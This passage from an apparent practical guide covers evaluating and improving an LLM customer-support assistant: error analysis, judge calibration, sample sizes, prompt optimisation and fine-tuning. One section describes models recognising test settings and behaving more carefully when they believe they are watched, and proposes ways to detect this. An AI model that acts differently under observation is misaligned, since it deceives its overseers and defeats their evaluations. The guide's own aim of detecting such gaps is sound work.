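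All these tests used runs already known to have failed, but live conversations come without that information. In a 2025 interview, *How to Master AI Evals*, Shankar described classroom demonstrations in which ChatGPT is given a faulty trace and asked whether the assistant was correct, and it answers "absolutely".

Evidence on automatic grouping is thinner. Anthropic's Clio did well at sorting artificial conversations, but it sorted them by topic, which can be read from the text. Whether two failures belong together depends on how the team would fix them. Husain and Shankar give the example of a model that puts "app crashes after login" and "login takes too long" under "login issues", although one is a stability problem and the other a performance problem. A model can also miss a type of failure. *Standout Ideas from Lesson 3 and Chapter 4 of the Course Reader* (Bakshi, 2025) describes a lesson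 in which ChatGPT grouped a set of notes and left out "Did not invoke tool".

Eval tools are improving. In September 2026, Husain (2026) and a colleague tried Anthropic's new eval tool for Claude Code on conversations from an apartment leasing assistant. It found problems with human handover, formatting and voice calls, though they didn't count the problems it missed. Husain called its performance the strongest of its kind so far. But the tool prompted them to choose a failure to test before they had read any conversations, so they couldn't tell whether its recommended choice mattered.

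Husain and Shankar have themselves moved towards automation. *Automating Error Analysis* (Husain, 2026) describes a tool of theirs in which a person writes the notes while an agent updates the failure types, checks earlier traces for each new type and chooses what to read next. They still want the person to read the first 30 traces without suggestions, because an agent's early guesses can bias the reader. This bias is plausible, since people in Beck and colleagues' experiment readily accepted wrong suggestions.

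The best argument for keeping a person involved is again that the shop has unwritten rules. Even a more capable model won't discover by itself that the head of support regards a repair offer without free postage as a failure. But other failures don't depend on such rules. Husain says he has found plenty of faults in specialised products without any expertise in the field, such as a chatbot mishandling a thought that someone splits across several short text messages. A good model should be able to spot those too.

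To measure how far to trust an agent's reading, the shop can have the head of support read 100 random conversations that the agent passed, without telling them the agent's verdict. If eight are failures, then about 8% of the conversations the agent passes are failures it missed. The shop can then use the notes on those eight to see whether the agent missed problems anyone could see or problems only the shop would recognize.

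## Evaluations: turning known failures into repeatable measurements

Through error analysis, the shop identified six failure types and counted how often each occurred. To find out whether a new version of the assistant has fewer failures of each type, the team must count them again in the same way. An eval works best if it covers a single failure type, because the team then knows what to fix when the score falls.

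| Failure type | The reply fails if | Grader |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for an order number the customer already gave | The customer's messages contain an order number and the reply asks for one | Code |
| Gives instructions for a different product | The search fetched the manual of a product that isn't in the order | Code |
| Promises a refund the shop doesn't owe | The shop owes nothing and the reply promises money | Code for the first part, LLM judge for the second |
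| Ignores a request for a human | The customer asked for a person and no handover followed | LLM judge for the first part, code for the second |
| States the wrong policy | It contradicts the rule in force on the purchase date | LLM judge |
| Overlooks a report of an electric shock | The customer mentions a shock, smoke or burning and the reply doesn't tell them to stop using the appliance | LLM judge, then a person for every case it flags |

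Grading with code is the best option wherever it works, because it costs almost nothing and always gives the same result for the same output. It can even handle some open-ended output. Husain says the GitHub Copilot team tested early versions on a large collection of projects that already had good unit tests. If a project's tests still passed with Copilot's code in place, the team counted the code as correct, however it was written.

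An LLM judge is for detecting failures that depend on what a response means. Code can use dates and prices to determine whether a shop owes a customer a refund, but not whether "we'll see you right" promises one.

Some failures need a human grader because nobody has described them yet. Reganti told O'Reilly that a person should grade replies until the team can write down how to evaluate them. She suggests having someone grade 100 or 200 examples and explain each grade, then using the explanations to write the judge's rubric. For marketing emails, the grader should be a marketer who knows the company's voice.

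### Building a judge

The judge that checks for wrong policies needs the customer's message, the purchase date, the rule in force on that date and the assistant's reply. Without the rule, it would have to infer the policy from what shops usually do. The judge fails the reply if it contradicts the rule and passes it otherwise.

Husain prefers grading each reply pass or fail to scoring it on a five-point scale, because graders struggle to tell a 3 from a 4 and someone still has to decide which score is good enough. Graders put the detail in a written critique of each reply. A scale can show small improvements that pass-or-fail grades miss, but only if graders use it consistently.

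In Husain's experience, adding graded examples with critiques to the judge's prompt often raises its agreement with people by 15 to 20%. At Honeycomb, whose Query Assistant turns plain-English questions into database queries, the judge agreed with the company's expert, Phillip Carter, more than 90% of the time after three rounds of revision. During those rounds, Carter noticed that he had been inconsistent about some borderline cases.

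Shankar and colleagues warn that a judge's prompt is as sensitive to small changes in wording as any other prompt. A team should therefore check the judge again after rewording its prompt or moving it to a new model.

### Development cases and held-out cases

The team needs two sets of test cases. It can read the development set as often as it likes while trying out fixes, but it runs the held-out set only when it is close to a release.

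If the team used a single set of cases both to choose prompts and to report results, its scores would soon be inflated. Suppose it tries 20 prompts on the same 100 cases, and every prompt has a true success rate of 90%. If the prompts fail on different cases, the best of them will score about 95% by luck. The team would choose that prompt, report 95% and see 90% in use. A prompt can also become tailored to the test cases, as when the developer of the database-query product rewrote its prompts until every test passed.

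Near-duplicates have to go in the same set, whether development or held-out. If 50 customers complain about one broken-down van, and half the complaints are in each set, the held-out score will partly measure how well the team has dealt with that van. Once the team has studied and fixed the held-out failures, those cases belong in the development set and the team needs fresh held-out cases. Similarly, an example in the judge's prompt can't also be used to test the judge's accuracy.

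Before release, a team may have no real cases and need to generate test queries. For a property assistant, Husain crossed four features, such as scheduling, with four scenarios, such as a search that finds nothing, and four kinds of customer. A language model can write a query for each of the 64 combinations. He has the model write only the queries, because expected answers would carry over its mistakes. The team also has to confirm that a query meant to find nothing does find nothing.

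After release, the team has to keep adding real cases to the reference dataset. In ZenML's summary of their interview, Reganti and Badam stress that evals catch only the errors a team already knows about. The bank underwriters' questions about past decisions, for example, were unexpected.

New failures and randomly sampled new cases should go into separate groups. Suppose the assistant passes 180 of 200 random cases, or 90%, and the team adds 50 recent conversations in which it failed. The score drops to 180 out of 250, or 72%, although the assistant hasn't changed. The 50 failures are useful for checking that old faults stay fixed, but they shouldn't count toward the pass rate.

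### Checking the judge against people

Suppose the head of support grades 200 random replies and finds 180 acceptable. The judge, which hasn't seen these grades, passes 162 of the 180 and fails 16 of the other 20. It agrees with the head of support on 178 replies, or 89%. A judge that passed every reply would agree on 180, or 90%, so a high agreement rate doesn't show that a judge can identify unacceptable replies.

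Two separate rates avoid this problem. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of acceptable replies that the judge passes, here 162/180 = 0.90. The true-negative rate (TNR) is the share of unacceptable replies that it fails, here 16/20 = 0.80. The judge that passes everything has a TPR of 1 and a TNR of 0.

The two rates also make it possible to correct the judge's scores. The replies that a judge passes are a mixture of acceptable ones it recognised and unacceptable ones it missed:

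observed rate = true rate × TPR + (1 − true rate) × (1 − TNR).

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + TNR − 1) / (TPR + TNR − 1).

If this judge passes 83% of the May version's replies, the true rate is (0.83 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.63/0.70, or 90%. If it passes 76% of the June version's replies, the true rate is 0.56/0.70, or 80%. The true pass rate fell by 10 points, but the judge's pass rate fell by only 7.

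This judge's uncorrected score is too low when the true rate is above 67% and too high when it is below, so good and bad versions look more alike than they are. Correcting an observed rate of 95% would give 107%, an impossible result that suggests the estimated TPR or TNR is wrong for these replies.

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the correction formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to LLM judges. In a simulation of a judge with a TPR of 0.9 and a TNR of 0.7, the usual 95% interval around the judge's raw score hardly ever contained the true rate, while the corrected interval did about 95% of the time.

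### How uncertain the correction is

The corrected rate inherits the uncertainty of the TPR and TNR. With only 20 unacceptable replies to go on, the shop's TNR could be anywhere from about 58% to 92%. For *n* judged replies, *m*₁ replies that people graded acceptable and *m*₀ that they graded unacceptable, the variance of the corrected rate *θ* is roughly

[ *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − *θ*)² × TNR(1 − TNR)/*m*₀ + *θ*² × TPR(1 − TPR)/*m*₁ ] / (TPR + TNR − 1)²,

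where *p* is the observed rate. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) also works out how this estimate varies from sample to sample.

With 1,000 judged replies, the shop's estimated pass rate of 90% has a margin of error of about 7 points either way. Judging a million replies would narrow the margin only to about 6 points, because the rest of the uncertainty comes from the 200 human grades. Those grades alone give 90% with a margin of about 4 points, so at this pass rate, adding the judge makes the estimate less precise.

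Lee and colleagues derive how accurate a judge must be before the corrected estimate beats one based on the human grades alone. If the TPR and TNR are equal, both have to be about 93% when the true pass rate is 90%, and about 85% when it is 50%. They tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers. None was accurate enough to help, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On an easier benchmark, even the small GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough. Stronger judges have come out since these tests.

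The shop can still save work by reusing the judge's TPR and TNR for later versions, which then need no new human grades. This is safe only if the judge's error rates stay the same across versions. Suppose the June version has the same true pass rate as May's, 80%, but writes longer replies, and the judge is biased toward longer replies. Its TNR falls from 0.80 to 0.60, so its observed pass rate rises from 76% to 80%. Applying May's correction to June's score gives 86%, which increases the false gain from 4 points to nearly 6.

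In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points better, but when Mistral Large judged the answers, Gemma looked 12.7 points worse. A correction shared between the two models widened the apparent gap to 33 points, with an interval far from zero. The judge graded Gemma's answers much less accurately than Qwen's. On mathematics, where the judge's accuracy seemed similar for both models, the shared correction still turned a practically equal result into a 9-point deficit. Two versions of the shop's assistant built on the same model should differ less than Gemma and Qwen, but a change of model could cause this problem.

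Fiedler got better results from a method called PPI++, which starts from the human grades:

estimate = human pass rate on graded replies + *λ* × (judge's pass rate on all replies − judge's pass rate on graded replies).

If the judge is poor, the weight *λ* shrinks towards zero and the estimate relies mainly on the human grades. In biology it correctly put Gemma ahead, but by about 15 points instead of 5. Lee and colleagues object that such methods go wrong if the graded replies have a different true pass rate from the rest. The shop can meet both papers' requirements by grading a fresh random sample from each version it wants to compare. Fiedler also advises reporting the TPR and TNR for each version and, if they differ much between versions, making a weaker claim instead of looking for a more favourable formula.

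### How many cases

Even if every test case is graded correctly, the pass rate has a margin of error because the cases are only a sample of what customers ask. The standard error of a pass rate *p* on *n* independent cases is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), and the 95% margin is 1.96 times that. A 90% pass rate on 200 cases has a margin of about 4 percentage points either way.

Comparing versions takes far more cases. Suppose the shop wants to notice a fall from 90% to 87%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance, called the power of the test, of detecting a real fall of that size. If each version gets different cases, the number needed for each is

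*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.87 × 0.13) / 0.03² ≈ 1,770.

Few teams have 3,540 graded cases. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends running both versions on the same cases and analysing the difference case by case. Some cases are hard for any version, and taking the difference cancels out this shared difficulty. How many fewer cases a team needs depends on how strongly the two versions' results correlate. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) puts the correlation between frontier models on popular benchmarks at 0.3 to 0.7.

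| Correlation between the versions' results | Cases needed to detect a fall from 90% to 87% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,770 |
| 0.3 | 1,240 |
| 0.5 | 890 |
| 0.7 | 540 |

At a correlation of 0.5, about 67 cases in every 1,000 would newly fail and 37 would newly pass. All the evidence about which version is better comes from those 104 cases, which are also the most useful to read.

With 200 shared cases, the shop could reliably detect only a fall of at least six or seven points. It can still catch serious single failures. If the new version pays one refund that the shop doesn't owe, the shop can investigate without a significance test.

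These figures assume independent cases. The shop's 50 answers to the kettle question, for example, provide little more evidence about the whole assistant than one answer would. Miller treats such groups as clusters and measures how correlated the results are within each one. On one reading test with many questions about each passage, the correct standard error was three times the one calculated by assuming independence.

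The usual formula, which relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), also fails for small samples. If the assistant passes 20 cases out of 20, the formula gives a margin of error of zero, even though the assistant could still fail on other cases. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* argues that the formula's error bars are usually much too narrow below a few hundred cases. Other methods, such as the Wilson interval, work better for small samples.

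### Repeated runs

The same version can also score differently on the same cases. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured this by running coding agents ten times each on 500 programming tasks, with no change between runs. The study covered three models, two software setups and two temperatures, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The gap between an agent's best and worst run ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Setting the temperature to zero didn't remove the variation. Two attempts at the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their text, and the agent then pursued a different solution.

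If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point difference on the same tasks takes about nine runs of each version, and a 1-point difference takes about 36. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns against looking at several runs and reporting the best. At that standard deviation, the best of ten runs of the same version would beat the average by about 2.3 points, which could be mistaken for an improvement.

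Repeated runs can't make up for a small set of cases. In one of Miller's examples, collecting two answers per case instead of one reduces the variance of the score by a third, and no number of answers can reduce it by more than two-thirds. Doubling the number of cases would halve the variance. If new cases are easy to collect and grade, the shop should add them before adding repeated runs.

Repeating each task shows how consistent an application is, which can't be seen from an average. One agent in a study by Bjarnason and colleagues solved 34.4% of tasks on a single attempt. It solved 52.9% at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% all five times. For a programmer who can run the tests and try again, the 52.9% figure may be the relevant one. A shop customer usually gets one answer, and customers who compare answers will expect them to match.

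### What sways a judge

A judge's errors do most damage when they favour one version over another, and reply length is a common cause. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (October 2026) found a verbosity bias in all five of the 2026 LLM judges it tested. Emotional tone and appeals to authority also affected verdicts. Position bias, where the order of two answers changes the verdict, was the best-known weakness of earlier judges but had almost disappeared, and it doesn't affect judges that grade one reply at a time.

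Judges differ in their biases. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), most models preferred longer answers, while Claude Sonnet 4 preferred shorter ones. Claude and GPT-4o penalized padding but still rewarded answers that were longer because they were more complete. If the June version writes longer answers than the May version, two teams with different judges could therefore disagree about which is better. Judges also differ in overall accuracy. Fiedler measured this as TPR + TNR − 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a coin toss. On the same mathematics answers, Mistral Large scored 0.40 to 0.52 and Gemma 4 31B scored 0.64 to 0.67.

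A judge may also favour its own output. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found this tendency in judges that grade answers about images, and found that their bias towards wordy answers was stronger than their position bias. Favouring its own output would matter if the shop used Claude to decide whether to move its assistant from Claude to GPT. But *Who Judges Matters* (2026) points out that a judge may prefer answers from its own family of models because they are better. Researchers can distinguish bias from a real difference in quality by using questions with checkable answers, and the shop could do so by using human grades.

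Averaging several judges removes only the errors they don't share, so three judges that agree are weaker evidence than they seem. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), judges' ratings of a response's verbosity had a 0.87 correlation with its length, compared with 0.44 for human ratings. People evidently don't consider a long answer verbose if they need all of it, and a whole panel of judges would miss that distinction. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* cites a similar result by Rao and Callison-Burch, in which LLM judges repeated one specialised grading model's error about 96% of the time when that model was wrong but very confident.

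To test for length bias, the shop can take 50 replies that the head of support failed, add two polite sentences to each without changing the substance, and count how many the judge now passes.

### The dispute over evals

Some successful teams say they rely on evals much less than this. *Why AI evals are the hottest new skill for product builders*, from Lenny's Newsletter, introduces an interview with Husain and Shankar. It calls evals "the new PRDs" (product requirements documents) and promises the truth about a "no evals" claim concerning Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

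Such a claim is easier to believe of a coding tool than of most products. Its developers use it all day and can recognise bad code, so their ordinary work gives them expert grading. Anthropic has also run its own programming tests on the underlying models. The shop's developers don't request refunds as part of their work, so they don't get expert grading this way.

Badam described a mixed approach in his own team, which makes OpenAI's coding agent Codex. According to ZenML, the team keeps evals to check that changes don't break the core functions, but doesn't try to cover everything. No dataset could cover all the tools and workflows that programmers connect to Codex. When the team changes the model in its code review product, it relies on A/B tests, which give different versions to randomly chosen groups of users. It watches whether the reviews find real mistakes and whether annoyed users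 switch the product off. Engineers also keep personal collections of hard problems to try on each new model. *Aishwarya and Kiriti on AI Products* (2025) adds that the team follows Twitter and Reddit for emerging problems.

Part of the disagreement is about what "evals" means. Reganti complained to O'Reilly that people now use the word for the whole process of building a product, calibrating it and running A/B tests. She has seen teams set out to build hundreds of evals, with perhaps ten leading to any action. On Lenny's Podcast, she and Badam applied Fowler's term "semantic diffusion", the loss of a word's meaning as it spreads. Data-labelling companies say their experts write evals when they mean notes from error analysis, and product managers hear that evals are the new PRDs. In the narrower sense of a repeatable measurement, a Codex engineer's collection of hard problems is an eval if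 the engineer grades it the same way each time. A complaint on Reddit may well lead to an eval, but it is not a repeatable measurement.

Whether to put more effort into replaying saved cases or running A/B tests depends on traffic and the harm a failure could cause. An A/B test can reveal failures that nobody thought to test for, but it can't use the same cases for both versions, so it needs the full 1,770 conversations per version. With 10,000 conversations a month, the shop would need about eleven days to detect a fall from 90% to 87%, even if it could grade every conversation correctly. Most A/B tests rely on weaker signals, such as how often users rephrase a question, and need more conversations. Codex has enough traffic for A/B tests, and its users can usually undo a bad suggestion. The shop could reasonably use an A/B test for a change in its assistant's tone. It shouldn't test on customers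 whether a new prompt overlooks electric shocks, because it can replay old reports of shocks in an afternoon.

### Models that recognise a test

Offline evals rely on a model behaving the same way in a test as it does with customers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that models increasingly distinguish test settings from real use. A model might recognize a test from a customer named Test User, an order number of 12345 or an unrealistically neat dilemma. If it then behaves more carefully than usual, the pass rate won't reflect how the model behaves with customers.

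This worry comes mainly from safety testing, where a model could have an incentive to hide how it would behave. A model has no obvious incentive to quote a returns deadline correctly in tests but wrongly to real customers. The risk is greater for an agent that can pay out money, and the shop wants to know how that agent behaves when it detects no monitoring.

Realistic tests reduce the problem. The shop can build its cases from real conversations, replace names and addresses with plausible ones, and use the same system prompt and tools as in live use. It can also have the same people grade 200 random live replies and 200 test replies under the same rubric. If 95% of the test replies pass and only 88% of the live ones, the gap is too large to attribute to chance. It could mean that the model recognises the test, or that the test cases are easier than what customers now ask. The team can find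 out by replaying the live conversations in the test system. If the new replies are just as bad, the old cases were too easy. If they are better, either the model is behaving differently in the test or the test system differs from the live one in a way the team has missed.

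## Choosing and making the change

The shop now has an eval for each of its six failure types, so it can tell whether a change helps. It still has to decide what to change. Suppose the team traces the 38 failures from its error analysis to six causes. The times below are rough estimates for a small team.

| Fault | Remedy | Cost and speed | How to undo it | What else it could break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
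| Unclear instruction (3 unwarranted refund promises) | Reword the system prompt | Minutes to write, hours to test | Restore the old text | Any conversation, since all of them include the prompt |
| Missing or outdated document (3 wrong policies) | Correct the document and refresh the search copy | Minutes, once someone finds its owner | Restore the document | Answers that draw on the document |
| Bad tool description (14 repeated requests for an order number) | Rewrite the description | Minutes to write, hours to test | Restore the old text | Use of that tool and similar ones |
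| Task too large for one step (6 sorting errors) | Split it into steps | Days, then slower and dearer replies | Hard once other code relies on the new steps | The passing of information between steps |
| Weak model (5 instructions for the wrong product) | Use a stronger model | Days of testing, then usually a higher price per reply | Easy until the supplier retires the old model | Anything, including prompts that suited the old model |
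| Behaviour that prompting cannot fix (7 ignored requests for a human) | Add ordinary code, or fine-tune | Days for code; often weeks for fine-tuning, mostly to collect correct answers | Switch off the code or return to the stored model | Little with code; anything with fine-tuning |

To choose between these remedies, a developer can rerun a stored trace with one thing changed. If pasting in the right policy corrects the reply, the fault was in the documents or the search. If the model sorts a message correctly when that is its only task, the original step was too large. If a stronger model succeeds with the same prompt, the old one may have been too weak. But a stronger model may also succeed by guessing what a vague instruction meant, so it's worth trying a clearer instruction first.

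A team can't try every prompt, so it can never be certain that prompting won't fix a fault. After several quite different prompts have failed, the shop could use ordinary code to handle requests for a human. A small classifier would detect these requests, and the code would transfer the customer regardless of what the assistant was about to write. Other conversations would not be affected.

The remedy that takes the least work and is easiest to undo is usually the best to try first. The electric shock case is an exception, because the shop can't spend a week testing ways to split the sorting step while customers use a dangerous kettle. It should send every message that mentions a shock to a person straight away, then look for a better remedy.

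### When a general improvement does harm

Rewording a prompt takes so little effort that teams often add standard advice to it without much thought. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* tested the effect of such advice on two small models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, with 30 cases for each of three tasks. The tasks were extracting details from a text as JSON, a strict format that other software can read; answering questions from supplied documents and citing them; and following instructions such as writing a set number of bullet points.

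The study compared the original short prompt with four additions: a brief reminder to follow instructions, generic rules at the end of the user's message, a full "improved" system prompt, and general guidance that explicitly kept each task's requirements. The table shows the number of cases that passed every check.

| Task and model | Original | Reminder | Generic rules | Full system prompt | Compatible guidance |
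|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction, Llama | 0 | 0 | 2 | 28 | 29 |
| Extraction, Qwen | 4 | 4 | 22 | 30 | 25 |
| Documents, Llama | 19 | 19 | 22 | 16 | 16 |
| Documents, Qwen | 26 | 24 | 9 | 16 | 21 |
| Instructions, Llama | 20 | 20 | 20 | 24 | 24 |
| Instructions, Qwen | 20 | 20 | 17 | 19 | 23 |
| **Total out of 180** | **89** | **87** | **92** | **133** | **138** |

The full system prompt raised the total from 89 to 133, but it would have hurt a company that used Qwen only to answer questions from documents, where correct answers fell from 26 to 16. The generic rules barely changed the total but cut Qwen's document score to 9.

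Most of the average gain came from the extraction task. With the original prompt, the models often put formatting marks or explanations around the JSON, which failed the check. Strict instructions about output corrected this fault, which nearly every extraction case had. The document task didn't have this fault. It needed citations, facts from the source and a set response when the documents held no answer, and the text added to the prompt seems to have distracted the models from these requirements. The average benefit of a piece of advice therefore depends on how many of the tested applications had the fault it corrects. The shop's assistant mostly answers from documents, so the document rows are the relevant ones.

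The study was small. One person wrote the prompts and the tests, 40 of the 90 cases came from templates, and each case ran only once per prompt. The document checks looked for citation marks and expected words, so they couldn't show that an answer was faithful to its source. Llama's fall from 19 to 16 could be chance, but Qwen's fall from 26 to 9 is too large to be chance. Current models are much stronger and may handle unnecessary rules better. The shop can check this by running its own evals before and after each edit.

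### Letting a program rewrite the prompt

A program can also search for a better prompt. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes one such method, Genetic-Pareto, which needs a starting prompt, some example cases and a way to score the results.

1. GEPA divides the cases into a learning set and a selection set, and scores the starting prompt on every selection case.
2. It picks a prompt from its pool, which at first contains only the starting prompt, and runs it on a few learning cases.
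3. The scoring function returns a number for each case and, where possible, written feedback, such as "promised £40, but the customer is owed a repair".
4. A language model reads the prompt, the traces and the feedback, works out what went wrong and writes a new prompt. If the application has several prompts, it rewrites one at a time.
5. GEPA reruns the same few cases. If the new prompt does better, GEPA scores it on the whole selection set and adds it to the pool. Otherwise it discards the prompt.
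6. GEPA repeats steps 2 to 5 until it has used up its allowance of runs, then returns the prompt with the best average on the selection set.

"Pareto" refers to how GEPA picks a prompt in step 2. Suppose the shop's pool contains three prompts with these scores on four selection cases:

| Prompt | Late return | Faulty kettle | Late parcel | Wants a human | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.40 |
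| B | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.65 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.58 |

Prompt A isn't the best on any case, so GEPA won't develop it further. B is best or joint best on three cases and C on two, so GEPA picks B with probability 3/5 and C with 2/5. A search that always developed the prompt with the best average would ignore C and whatever it contains about handing customers to a human. When Agrawal and colleagues compared the two methods on four tasks, such a search gained 6 points and GEPA gained 12.

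On six tasks, including mathematics and answering questions from several documents, GEPA raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average score from 53.0 to 65.2 and Qwen3 8B's from 45.2 to 54.9. An earlier prompt optimiser, MIPROv2, raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average to 58.7 and Qwen3 8B's to 47.8. Reinforcement learning, which changes the model's weights by rewarding good results, raised Qwen3 8B's average to 48.9. It did better than GEPA on competition mathematics, but used 24,000 runs per task, compared with roughly 1,800 to 7,100 for GEPA.

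### What later tests of GEPA found

Some of the starting prompts were bare. One contained only an instruction to produce a search query from a question and a summary, so there was plenty to add. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues, 2026) tested GEPA on two newer models. GEPA raised accuracy on mathematics from 83% to 90% for Qwen3.8-27B and from 85% to 91% for DeepSeek V4 Flash. It helped neither model on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one document, and for Qwen it returned the starting prompt unchanged. Agrawal and colleagues had reported gains of 20 and 31 points on HotpotQA, but their system had to search for the documents, while the models in the 2026 study received them. In a pilot that started from a carefully written prompt, neither GEPA nor a rival optimiser found an improvement. A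 team that has already worked hard on its prompt should therefore expect less from GEPA.

It also won't reliably make up for a weak model. In *HALLMARK* (2026), a study of models that check citations, GEPA improved Claude Haiku 4.5, but it still did worse than frontier models using the ordinary prompt. A prompt optimised for one model may not suit another. *Beyond the Answer* (2026) found that GEPA's prompt did best on the model it was optimised for, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better with human-written prompts. Agrawal and colleagues gained 9 points by transferring prompts from Qwen3 8B to GPT-4.1 Mini, but they measured the gain against the bare starting prompts.

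The most detailed test concerns overfitting, where a prompt suits the test cases better than it suits the job. Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, used GEPA on an agent that writes reports with citations. They used 24 cases for learning, 24 for selection and 500 held-out cases, with no topic in more than one set. On a scale from 0 to 1, the winning prompt gained 0.202 on the selection cases but only 0.079 on the held-out ones. Scores rose on 287 of the 500 held-out cases and fell on 147.

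Nearly half of the winning prompt consisted of questions from the learning set with their answers, but these did not cause its inflated score. The prompt gained only about 0.09 on those questions, much the same as on new topics. Lumer and colleagues attribute the inflated score to luck in choosing the best of several prompts on 24 cases with an unreliable judge.

A formula from Giummarra and colleagues makes it possible to check this. If *k* new prompts are no better than the old one, the best of them will still appear to gain roughly

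(σ / √*n*) × √(2 ln *k*),

where *n* is the number of selection cases and σ is the standard deviation, across cases, of the difference between the new and old scores. The held-out results imply a σ of about 0.32. GEPA produced six new prompts, so the formula gives about 0.12, almost exactly the gap between 0.202 and 0.079. It overestimates when there are few prompts, and a more exact calculation gives 0.08. Luck could still explain most of the gap.

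The type of feedback also mattered. The held-out score rose by 0.075 on average when the model that rewrote the prompts received separate comments on whether the links worked, whether the sources were relevant and whether they supported the claims, but fell by 0.021 when it received one overall number. Each average comes from only two runs, but the result makes sense because a score of 0.6 alone doesn't show the model what to correct. The written critiques that the shop's graders already produce could therefore help with optimisation.

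A person should read the winning prompt before using it. Lumer and colleagues deleted the memorised answers from theirs and kept the general rules, such as one citation per claim. On 100 held-out cases, the shorter prompt kept a little over half the gain, though the uncertainty was large enough that it might have kept all or none of it. The full prompt was more than three times as long as the original, and with it the agent processed about 32% more text per question.

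### Fine-tuning on failures from live use

Fine-tuning makes most sense for a narrow job that a small, cheap model does thousands of times a day. Airbnb and NVIDIA have both retrained models on records of live use. *Pioneer Agent* (Atreja, White and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Fastino Labs, controlled by Claude Sonnet 4.6, that automates the whole repair. In one case study, the system repaired a small model that sorted requests to a virtual assistant into 30 types and had got 453 of 2,999 wrong.

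The agent first reads the traces, each of which contains the request, the model's answer, the correct answer and a pass or fail verdict. It then groups the failures and looks for causes. For example, the model had labelled 39 questions about flight status as questions about the time, apparently because such questions often began with "how long". The agent sets aside failures that training can't fix, such as those caused by a wrong label in the data, and tests the others by writing new requests that should trigger the same mistake.

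Next, the agent builds a training set, here of 1,254 examples. Some are failures with corrected answers, and others are "hard negatives", which look similar but need a different answer. The hard negatives keep the model from learning to treat every "how long" as a question about flights. The agent trains at least two versions, always starting from the original base model. By default, it accepts a version only if that version gets at least 96% of the old failures right and makes at most two new mistakes on a sample of requests the model used to get right.

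The new model corrected 450 of the 453 failures and made one new mistake in a sample of 198. The agent then added 17 examples to fix two of the remaining errors, but the score dropped from 99.3% to 98.5%, so it went back to the previous version. The repair took an hour and cost about $3.48 in computing.

Atreja and colleagues present this as a rise from 84.9% to 99.3%, but the first figure is the share of all 2,999 requests that the old model got right, and the second is the share of its 453 failures that the new model corrected. The corrected failures were also in the training set, so the new model had been trained on many of the answers. To test whether it had learned the distinction, the team would have to keep some failures out of training. One new mistake in 198 is compatible with a true rate as high as 2.8%, or about 70 of the 2,546 requests that the old model got right.

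The requests came from a public dataset with known answers, not from customers. Seven further tests used artificial logs to which the researchers had added typing errors, altered numbers, false premises and attempts to hijack the model. Harmful examples made up 15% of the first batch, 25% of the second and 40% of the third. On school mathematics with Qwen3-8B, the agent's accuracy rose from 75.9% to 81.2%, while the accuracy of a simple method that retrained on everything fell from 71.6% to 64.7%.

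The claim in the paper's summary that simple retraining "degrades by up to 43 points" is misleading. On trivia questions, simple retraining ended 43 points behind the agent, but its own accuracy fell only from 34.0% to 33.1%. On science questions, its accuracy rose by 3 points. Simple retraining was also a weak baseline, since it learned from many of its own uncorrected mistakes and couldn't return to an earlier version. In a fairer comparison on mathematics, where every example had a correct answer, the agent scored 72.2% and training on clean examples alone scored 71.2%, a difference of about six cases out of 572. Most of the benefit probably came from leaving out bad examples. The researchers knew which examples were bad because they had made them, but in live use the agent has to identify them itself.

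The shop's traces don't include correct answers. Someone in support would have to write several hundred, which would take far longer than the training. User ratings can't replace these answers, since a thumbs-down doesn't show what the right reply was.

### Forgetting

Fine-tuning changes weights that the model uses for all its tasks, so training the model on one task can make it worse at another. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. If the shop trained its model further on 200 conversations about faulty goods, the model might start offering repairs to people whose parcels were late.

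The usual remedy for forgetting is replay, mixing old training examples with the new ones. When Pioneer Agent repairs an already fine-tuned model, it includes a sample of about 10 to 20% of the previous training set. Both of its detailed case studies started from a base model, so they had no earlier training set to replay and are weak evidence about forgetting.

Restarting from the base model, as Pioneer Agent does, prevents damage from building up across training rounds. But it discards everything the model learned in earlier rounds, except what the new training set teaches again. If the shop had 3,000 old examples, a 10% sample would keep only 300. For a small model, training on all 3,000 plus the 200 new ones would be safer and would need little extra computing.

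The shop should also check its old examples, since many of the replies quote the abolished returns period. It should correct or remove those replies before training, and keep a separate set of old cases to test for forgetting.

### Correcting a model's fault in the product

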